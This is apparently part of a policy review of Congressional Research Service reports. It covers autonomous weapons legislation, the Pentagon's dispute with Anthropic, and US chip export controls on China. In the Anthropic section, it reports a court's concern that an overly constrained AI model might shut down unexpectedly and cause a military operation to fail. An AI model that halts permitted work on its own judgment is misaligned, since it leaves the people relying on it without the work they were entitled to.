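Some critics want a legal minimum of human control instead. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy helps when communications fail and decisions have to be fast, but calls for a "statutory floor on human involvement" in decisions to kill. Its main argument is that unreliable weapons would make the military less effective.

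A statute would be harder for DOD to change than the directive, which it can rewrite or waive by itself, but what the statute requires matters at least as much. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, describes two Senate bills with different requirements. Elissa Slotkin's would forbid lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization. Adam Schiff's would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. If Slotkin's bill means approval of each target, the radar-hunting drone could not attack after losing contact with its operator, which is when its autonomy is most useful. If approving the launch is enough, the bill would add little to the present rules. In March 2026 Sayler added a question about restricting "the use of LAWS without human involvement", but she did not explain the choice between requiring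 approval of each target and requiring approval only of the launch, which members would have to make.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Sayler published an Insight on the dispute between DOD and Anthropic (IN12669) on March 13, 2026, two weeks after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It starts with the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that DOD awarded to Anthropic and three other AI companies in July 2025. According to press reports, the military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how DOD was using the model, and DOD began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use. DOD then asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully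 autonomous weapons.

The brief clarifies that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), so "all lawful purposes" could include them. Sayler adds that DOD is not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so the argument was about whether it would be allowed to do so in the future.

Sayler is fair on the facts but less even with the arguments. She quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but she gives the Pentagon's demand without explaining why a company's restrictions might be dangerous. The Pentagon's argument later persuaded a majority of the federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the risk that an overly constrained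 model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Sayler also leaves out a point against the Pentagon, its threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which Semafor's *Debatable* had reported in February.

Sayler says that if Congress wants more oversight, it could write the directive into law, require more notifications or restrict funding. That condition satisfies the neutrality rule, but her options all add oversight. She doesn't mention leaving the policy as it is, or barring contractors from limiting lawful military uses. She also treats Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" as the directive's out-of-the-loop category, whereas Horowitz and Kahn think the two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by the term.

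The April 21 edition contains a serious mistake, which would lead readers to think that Anthropic had no court ruling left in its favor. Sayler added that a district court had issued an injunction in Anthropic's favor and that an appeals court had then denied the company a stay, "thus undoing the lower court's injunction". The denial did not undo the injunction, because the two courts were considering different designations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a companion brief updated on October 14, explains that DOD had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws and that Anthropic had challenged the designations in two courts. The California injunction covered one designation and Trump's order, while the appeals court in Washington was considering the other designation.

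In August the California judge permanently blocked the designation under review in that court, as well as Hegseth's order that other contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so DOD can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. A bipartisan group of former officials has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). CRS issued a new edition of the Insight on October 7, twelve days after the appeals ruling. Its opening, which Targeted News Service reproduced, still begins with Trump's February order. The companion brief is the better guide to the lawsuits because it treats the two cases separately. It also lists waiting for the courts among Congress's options.

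### A new command and the laws on reporting

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. CRS followed on November 19 with an Insight (IN12757) by Sayler and Daniel Gettinger, a defense policy analyst. Targeted News Service carried the Insight's opening, which begins with a memorandum Hegseth issued on the day of the announcement to the official who manages DOD's unmanned systems.

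Congress influences this mostly through funding. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the command's start-up funds depend on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October. In June, before Hegseth announced the command, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed permitting but not requiring one, partly because of Ukraine's example, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The command would not by itself change what Directive 3000.09 allows.

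So far Congress has mainly asked to be told things. Sayler's March 2026 brief lists three provisions from recent NDAAs:

| Law | What DOD must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 | What LAWS it has approved and deployed, every year through 2029 |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 | Any waiver it issues under the directive |

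None of the three provisions stops DOD from approving a weapon. But members of the defense committees may know more than CRS can publish, because the yearly report under section 1066 should answer the question that Sayler's brief now leaves open. Sayler left section 1061, the newest of the three, out of the Anthropic Insight, even in the April edition, which came out almost a month after she had described the provision in the brief.

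The fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill could go further. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The House committee's text included a program for reporting AI incidents and an update of policy on autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers the Senate committee's provisions. Horowitz and Kahn criticize those provisions as dozens of pages of overly detailed regulation. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include strong limits in the final law.

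### Whether legislators used these papers

Some of this legislation covers the same subjects as the CRS papers, but that is weaker evidence of influence than a citation by name. In IF11294 Sayler asks whether the executive branch keeps Congress adequately informed about LAWS, and Congress has passed three reporting requirements. In the Insight she suggests writing the directive into law, and senators are now drafting detailed rules. Most of the identifiable readers are outside Congress. The Naval Institute reprinted the brief, Horowitz and Kahn link to it, and MeriTalk summarized the companion brief on Anthropic.

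In the Anthropic case, the dates suggest that lawmakers influenced CRS rather than the reverse. On February 26, Slotkin blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set limits on AI in lethal weapons, as quoted in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Sayler's Insight came out 15 days later and links to that article as evidence that some lawmakers wanted Congress to act.

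## The reports on chip export controls and AI competition with China

Companies train and run AI models on advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Since 2018 the US government has tried to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Karen Sutter explains how in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642), which the Congressional Research Service published on August 22, 2025, and updated on September 19.

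The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. It can require a company to get a license before exporting a product and can refuse the license. According to Sutter, the government wants to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, partly because China uses commercial technology for its military.

### How the controls work

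BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organizations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to sell them controlled goods needs a license. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list and added the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to it.

BIS can also restrict chips based on their capabilities, regardless of the buyer. In October 2022, it began requiring licenses to export chips above certain performance limits to China, along with some of the equipment used to make them.

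The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made in other countries. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or equipment to make a chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for that chip. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, extended it to advanced computing in 2022 and applied it to more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2024.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. The United States and 18 partner countries would have been exempt. Most other countries could have bought a limited amount of computing power, and BIS would normally have refused licenses for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries or renting time on chips there.

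Sutter was only partly right to write that the Trump administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission in May 2025 but left the rule in its regulations until November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS never enforced the rule, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long period in which it was unclear which parts were still valid. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licenses to supply companies headquartered in China, because that requirement predated the rule.

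### Nvidia's chips for China

A large AI model needs many chips that constantly exchange data. The October 2022 limits applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at this exchange, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China. Sutter reports that Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. This put the new chips under the limit but left most of their computing power intact.

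BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, so slowing the link no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processor cores. The H20 is much worse at training models, but it has fast memory and is good at running trained ones. In spring 2025 BIS required a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia started planning two more chips. The government soon reversed itself and allowed H20 sales, in August according to Sutter's text but in July according to her table.

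Sutter uses this sequence to show the weakness of a fixed limit. Once BIS publishes one, a chip designer knows exactly what it may still sell. The criticism is fair, but Nvidia's sales under the limit were legal, and its Chinese customers got weaker chips. Sutter doesn't say how much weaker. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power, so the 2023 limits were far more effective than the 2022 ones.

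The Entity List has a similar problem, since it covers only the companies and subsidiaries that BIS names. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a group backed by the Chinese government and reportedly moved research staff and designs there. BIS didn't list Honor, which went back to buying American technology. Licenses are another gap. Over about six months starting in November 2020, BIS reportedly approved over $100 billion in exports to Huawei and SMIC, both on the list.

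Eleven days after Sutter's update, BIS issued a rule extending the list to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027, so the list still doesn't automatically cover affiliates.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a chatbot that became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The Congressional Research Service covered it that July in an In Focus brief, *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (IF13051). DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model for under $5.6 million on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 were around $79 million.

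DeepSeek got its $5.6 million figure for V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. CRS cites analysts who object that this leaves out the cost of acquiring the chips, which would be tens of millions of dollars. The figure also leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, though CRS doesn't mention these. A company starting from nothing would have to spend far more than $5.6 million to produce V3.

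Some of the savings were real, though. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, but it uses only some of them for each input, a technique American companies had already shown could cut costs. DeepSeek also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, which saves memory and computation.

CRS leaves open what DeepSeek's success means for export controls. It describes a debate over whether the controls slow China down or push Chinese companies to find cheaper methods, and it mentions US investigations into whether DeepSeek bought banned chips through Singapore. But according to the dates in the brief, the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023. So if DeepSeek did use H800s, V3 shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the first rule allowed, and is little evidence of what China could do without Nvidia.

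CRS is more careful in the brief, writing that DeepSeek "claims" to have used H800s, while Sutter states this as a fact in R48642. But the brief dates the H100 controls to November 2022, a month late.

### The case for looser and for tighter controls

Sutter attributes the policy arguments to "some stakeholders" and "others". Those who want looser controls think that selling China advanced chips would help American companies compete and might keep Chinese customers dependent on them. They also worry that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Their opponents reply that China can't yet make enough good chips, so selling it American ones would give away an advantage.

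The vague attributions hide who has an interest in the outcome. Sutter's footnotes to this passage cite news stories about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the controls, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whose company had billions of dollars in sales at stake. Members of Congress should know this when they weigh the arguments, without having to read the footnotes.

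Her choice and order of facts favor tighter controls. When she reports the worry that controls encourage Chinese chipmakers, she immediately answers that China was already pursuing self-reliance. That is a good answer, but she doesn't test the case for controls in the same way. She has a long section on loopholes and Chinese pressure but none on costs. A footnote shows that American sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, but she never discusses what such losses might do to American companies' research.

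The second edition leans further than the Congressional Research Service's first:

| Subject | August 22, 2025 | September 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes and Chinese countermeasures | About two pages | About four pages |
| Putting BIS rules into law | "codifying existing BIS rules" | The same, "to counter PRC and industry pressure to dilute or reverse such rules" |
| Remaining gaps | Suggests that BIS report on China's progress | Also suggests considering new controls to close them |

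The added words about pressure imply that the rules deserve protection, a point on which the stakeholders disagree. None of Sutter's options for Congress would loosen the controls. CRS cut a milder remark about AI regulation from R45178 in 2019, so its reviewers could reasonably have cut this one too. In Sutter's defense, Congress oversees BIS and needs to know where the controls fail, and she documents the failures well.

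### The government's share of the sales

BIS approved exports of the H20 on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Sutter raised two possible legal problems without resolving either. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, although the government may charge a fee for a service it provides. A federal statute also bars BIS from charging for export licenses.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and that the government would take 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a short legal analysis from March, explains how this works. The chips come from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them. The government collects a 25% import tariff, and the chips then go on to China.

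Calling the charge an import tariff may not make it constitutional. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exports because they burdened exporting itself. The H200s would probably never enter the United States without the testing requirement, and the tariff exempts most, perhaps all, chips that stay in the country. Supporters can argue that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in America. The government would have trouble defending the charge as a testing fee, because it depends on the chips' value rather than the cost of testing.

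The statute forbids fees "in connection with" a license application, and CRS found no court decision on what that phrase covers. The tariff's legal basis is also a problem. The tariff relies on a trade law that lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, but CRS suggests that the government may instead be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

Courts may never answer these questions. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records. CRS concludes that if nobody with the right to sue does so, Congress's response may in practice decide whether the president can make such deals. This analysis is more balanced than R48642 because it gives the supporters' answer to each main objection.

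### Chip policy since the H200 approval

R48642 and the DeepSeek brief both came out before the H200 approval. Sutter describes a pattern of Nvidia weakening its chips to fit the rules, which the approval broke because the government changed the rules to fit an existing chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption against licenses for the H200 with a case-by-case review.

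Nvidia's H200 sales to China started slowly. In late February, a Commerce official told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, another told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and had stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

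China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips. Sutter had suggested that China might be pressing for access to better chips when it raised security concerns about the H20. China's later refusal of most H200s, which are much better than the H20, casts doubt on that inference. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's newest models, but Feldgoise's explanation is simpler.

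The same month, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of computing power in other countries, which Sutter had listed as a gap. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's reported cluster of 2,048 H800s would be well over it. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

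BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It exempted American companies operating there if exporters report the sales. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. R48642 has no comparable estimate for the earlier controls.

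Sutter's advice on oversight concentrates on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Members of Congress who question only BIS could therefore miss the officials who made the main decisions.

CRS does not appear to have updated R48642 since September 2025. EveryCRSReport.com still had the September text in March 2026, two months after the H200 rule. That text describes the H20 as the latest chip Nvidia has modified for China and does not mention the H200. CRS has kept up with related subjects, publishing the legal analysis and, on August 20, a report on China's production of older types of chip (summarized by Legis1, a political news service).

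### Whether Congress used these reports

No hearing, member's letter or bill is known to cite R48642 or the DeepSeek brief. The documented influence is that of Congress on CRS. Sutter cites letters in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and five Democratic senators objected to the H20 sales. Her August edition suggested making BIS report to Congress every quarter on its licensing decisions. By then the Senate had already passed a bill requiring annual reports, and her September edition records that the bill had become law.

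Congress later took up other ideas for supervising chip sales. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. It would require the government to notify Congress of any chip sale to an adversary if the chip is at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Sutter had described the H20 in detail, but the press had too, and Mast was responding to Trump's decision on the H200.

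Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks objected to the first H200 license in March 2026 after reading it. Disclosure rules prevented them from describing its terms, so they knew more about the license than CRS could publish.
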